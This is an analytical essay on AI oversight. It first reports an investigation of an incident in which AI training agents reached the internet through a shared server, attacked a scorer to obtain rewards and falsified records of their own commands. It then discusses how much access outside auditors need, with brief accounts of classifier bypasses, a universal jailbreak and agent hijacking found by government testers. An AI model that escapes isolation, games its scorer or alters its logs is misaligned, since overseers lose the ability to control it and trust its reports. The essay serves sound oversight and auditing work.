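There is strong evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer, but it is less clear that this was their main motive. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say that the two motives were often hard to separate.

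The timing supports their interpretation. The agents could already calculate flags more than two days before the main attack, and many were confident that nobody could solve their task in the intended way. Those agents would have had little use for a stolen answer, though others may still have hoped to copy a legitimate solution.

Missing transcripts are probably not a serious problem. To check, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and a likely author for six more. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only around 30%. The investigators needed the larger set to discover that some agents had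 falsified parts of their own transcripts.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had replaced the recorded output of some of their commands to try to develop a way to fool the scorer. Someone tracing a crash in mruby doesn't have this difficulty. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it supplied, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

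The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves. They gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

Even an honest and complete record of an agent's reasoning may not show the cause of its behaviour. There is some reason to trust these records of reasoning, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and a search found no attempt to disguise their reasoning, although they put great effort into altering the record of their actions. But many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

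The researchers who found the toxic persona feature could switch it on and off and see what changed. A comparable test here would tell the same agents how OpenAI really scored the task and check whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they did not have the model, so their account of the motive rests on what the agents wrote.

### Matching faults to repairs

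CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company's report describes faults at several levels and announces repairs for most of them.

| Possible fault | Evidence | Repair that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: agents could reach the internet through a shared server | They did so in May and again in July, by different routes | Virtual machines for risky code, two independent layers of network controls, and automated attacks to test them |
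| Evaluation design: some tasks were impossible | No model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group | ExploitGym switched off; the plan has no specific step for finding impossible tasks |
| Training incentives: agents earned rewards for getting around restrictions | Such behaviour became more common during a training run | Training that discourages it, and thresholds at which staff must intervene |
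| Monitoring and response: warnings did not stop the runs | Staff noticed related activity in May and June | Automated reading of the agents' reasoning, and a pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

Better isolation is the easiest of these repairs to test, and OpenAI needs it whatever the cause, but it would not change what an agent does when it finds a gap in it. Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would also help, but tasks elsewhere can be impossible by accident. In May, one of the first attempts to get around the restrictions came from an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it could not download.

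The earliest evidence comes from a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test only by sending inputs and observing outputs. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it. OpenAI thus rewarded the agent for gaining white-box access in a black-box task. The main model had also trained while agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the server.

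OpenAI's evidence is mostly that such behaviour increased during training, which doesn't prove that any particular reward caused the attack. OpenAI also found that giving agents the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary, but it comes from changing the conditions agents run in, so it is better evidence that the behaviour depends partly on how OpenAI runs a model. Even that reduction may not be enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

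OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. Staff had also seen part of the problem in June and let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than earlier detection.

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their goals, but "rare" is hard to reconcile with the events of May and June. Training comes closest of the four faults to being the root cause, because an agent that respects its limits does not exploit a gap in them. It is also the fault whose repair outsiders are least able to check.

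When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing some of the repairs, such as tools to halt all runs of a particular test across the company and to end a run automatically if staff don't respond to an alert. If agents escape again, the escape alone won't show whether the new controls failed or OpenAI had not yet applied them to that run.

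## How much access outside evaluators of AI should have

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research could read what the agents had written, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how training had produced the behaviour. People already disagreed about whether outsiders should be able to check such things themselves. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an audit, by which they mean a structured evaluation of an AI system's risks, can't be rigorous if the auditor has only black-box access. In February of that year, a professional algorithm auditor replied that black-box access is fine.

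### Five limits of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues list five limitations. Two mainly concern finding failures, and the other three concern explaining or fixing them.

| Limitation | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Finding failures |
| Auditors can't study the system's components separately | Tracing failures in order to fix them |
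| Results depend on which inputs the auditor chose, and can mislead | Finding failures |
| Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong | Explaining failures |
| Results give little guidance on repair | Fixing failures |

An auditor who tests a model on random inputs can easily miss rare failures. If the model fails on one in 10,000 of these inputs, an auditor who tries 1,000 will see no failure about 90% of the time. The auditor would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a failure that an auditor is unlikely to find may still be easy to exploit.

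The third limitation gets worse if the developer knows the tests, because the developer can then train the model to pass them without correcting whatever caused the failures.

An auditor can try to explain a model's output by changing part of the input and watching how the output changes, but Casper and colleagues cite research in which such methods often misidentified the cause. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer doesn't help much either, because the explanation often differs from what led to the answer.

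One argument for giving evaluators more than black-box access is that black-box results mostly let a developer train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Proponents cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. Those experiments show that the safety training was shallow, but not that a developer with internal tools would have done better.

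### What weights, fine-tuning and records add

An auditor with the weights can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how much a small change in each part of the input would affect some score, such as the probability of a wrong answer. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. The simplest black-box way to estimate the gradient is to change one number at a time and query the model again, which takes more than 150,000 queries. An auditor with the weights can get all the values by running one calculation forwards and backwards through the model. Casper and colleagues therefore describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

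Gradients are harder to use on text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. They can still guide searches, which have found strings that look like nonsense but make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. A person writing prompts would be unlikely to think of these strings.

Searches of this kind on open models produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time whose weights were secret. This is good evidence that white-box methods are useful, but weaker evidence that auditors need the weights of the particular model they are auditing.

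An auditor can also change a model's activations directly instead of looking for an input that would produce the same change. This attack may expose a failure even when nobody can guess which input would trigger it. If the model still behaves well under the attack, the auditor has more reason to trust it than if it had only been tested with a list of prompts.

Internal access may also help show that a fault is absent. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in conversations, but with access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. However, a classifier may fail because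 it is too weak, and one that succeeds shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. This matters most if an attacker could steal the weights or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

Development records help auditors find failures and trace their causes. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material that others had overlooked, including images of child abuse. If an auditor knows that the people who rated a model's answers all had similar backgrounds, the auditor has an idea of which biases to test for. Internal test results let the auditor concentrate on what the developer didn't test. If the auditor finds a problem, the records may connect it to a dataset or a decision.

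### An auditor's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms for their effects on people, went through all five points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

She rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She also thinks that even the people who wrote an algorithm cannot "understand" it.

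She agrees that black-box auditors can't study components separately but doesn't consider this a flaw. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where. If a health algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit only needs to show that it does.

She argues that even if a system reasons badly, this doesn't matter as long as it consistently passes discrimination tests. She accepts that checking this takes a set of tests rather than one. She also agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but only because she thinks nearly all explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and she wants auditors to measure harm instead.

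Repair is a job for engineers rather than evaluators, because someone paid for both the audit and the repair would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones they could fix.

### Two meanings of "audit"

O'Neil and Casper et al. disagree partly because they describe different jobs. Suppose a hospital program chooses patients for extra care, and the records cover 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients who were equally ill. If the program chose 300 of the white patients and 200 of the Black patients, an auditor can establish the unequal treatment from the records without seeing inside the program.

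The records don't show why the program did this. It may have learned from doctors' biased decisions, it may have had less complete data on Black patients, or a separate rule may have removed people from the list afterwards. Each cause needs a different fix. To identify the cause, someone needs the training data, or at least the list before and after the rule was applied.

For this kind of audit, O'Neil is right that outputs are enough, and real records are better than invented test cases. Her method works less well for a new language model. Before release, there are no records of how the model treats real people, and records from after release don't include attacks that nobody has tried. Consistently good results are also less reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic, or when the model has a hidden trigger, as the sleeper agents did.

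Her warning about conflicts of interest is a good reason to keep auditors out of the repair, but they can still check the diagnosis. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack and treated them as a server problem. An outside auditor would have needed much of the evidence the staff had to catch that mistake.

### What has changed since 2024

Casper and colleagues described audits as of January 2024, when every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box, sometimes with limited documentation. Many of their examples concern models that developers have long since replaced.

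Later results support Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors development records better than their case for giving them weights. Some models that deliberately underperformed went undetected by auditors with black-box access, but in AuditBench the best tools worked from outside the model. AI agents have since reduced ten well-understood faults, mostly by further training, which is close to the kind of repair that Casper and colleagues distrusted.

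Practice had changed less by the start of 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. Some evaluators had gained access to models' written reasoning but often had very little time. Two organisations that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week.

### What government testers found with inside information

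In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described what government testers had found when given more than ordinary access. The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both organizations tested its classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. Anthropic gave them early versions of the classifiers, a description of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and models with all, some or none of the protections. They could also see the classifiers' scores.

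A tester learns much more from a harm score than from a refusal. If rewording a request lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.91, the classifier may still block it, but the tester knows to try similar changes next. A tester who saw only the refusals couldn't tell that the rewording had helped.

The testers found that a note falsely claiming human review could get harmful material past a classifier. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example. Project Zero asks software vendors for this kind of repair, but Anthropic gives no test results showing how complete it was.

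OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it could switch off some protections to test others separately. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of the classifiers.

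CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but later tested the public version. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The early access had helped CAISI understand how the system was built, but the rest of the work was apparently close to ordinary black-box testing.

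Neither company mentions giving the testers weights or activations. These projects are therefore evidence for giving testers separate access to components and inside information about safeguards, but not for giving them full white-box access. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details. Nobody ran the same tests without them, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

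Inside information can also lead testers to failures that attackers are unlikely to reach. During UK AISI's tests, OpenAI switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Such a failure may still be worth fixing, because an attacker might find a way to reach it that sets off fewer warnings.

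### What deeper access costs

Developers' most obvious worry is that someone will steal the weights. Keeping the file private doesn't fully prevent this. One step in a model multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce another list,

y = Wx

If a model computes y = Wx, where x contains n numbers, an auditor who sees x and y for n linearly independent inputs can calculate W exactly. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the width of its layers.

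Evaluators may also learn trade secrets, such as how a company selects its training data, and those who work for several developers could accidentally reveal one developer's secrets to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. The developer's staff also have to spend time on security and answering questions, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

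Several arrangements fall between open access and none. A developer can run an auditor's calculations on its own servers and return only the results, so the auditor never holds a copy of the weights. The auditor could first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data. Casper and colleagues call the most flexible version "de facto white-box" access, but say nobody has yet worked out how to make it both flexible and secure.

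On-site access, in which the auditor works in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement, is simpler. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

Greater access does not make an evaluator independent. Companies may prefer auditors who produce favourable results, which gives other auditors a reason to ask for less access. Help from the developer can also reduce independence. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. It was probably right, since it knew the model best, but a developer that helps design the tests can also influence the results.

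Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for tests of dangerous abilities, so that companies and evaluators can at least say clearly what they have agreed on.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters that can be switched off | Basic facts about training data, instructions and safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
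| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large gains in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and custom training | Also detailed data records and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

They think companies could already provide the second level safely. They also warn that one kind of access can't simply replace another. For instance, a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from outside even with the complete dataset, and more information is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read it.

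### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally protected documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content.

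METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent for checking redactions. Anthropic shared its draft report with METR both with and without redactions, so METR could compare what the public would read with what the company had written.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

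Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can use unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

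Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will examine, including whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. This is close to the question that METR and Redwood couldn't answer. Apollo will have training data and records of the behaviour that OpenAI flagged, so it has a much better chance of finding a cause than they did.

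The access is less than Altman promised, though. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the company hasn't kept the September pledge.

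These limits matter because an employee can mention a problem that an outsider wouldn't know to look for. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

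### Voluntary access and legal powers

A company can also withdraw access that it gave voluntarily. A year after praising its work with UK AISI, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

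Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, although "other technical means" could cover them. Source code alone would reveal little about a language model's behaviour. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models only since August 2026, and it isn't clear whether it has used this power yet.

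The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code as requiring at least their first level of access, but accept that others may read it differently.

Anthropic supported several US state bills on AI transparency, including SB 315 in Illinois. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer considered such laws enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block a dangerous model. A law requiring these tests would have to specify what the testers may see. Google told European legislators in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always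 be better than reading source code. A developer that agrees could meet a general duty to be tested by offering only black-box access.
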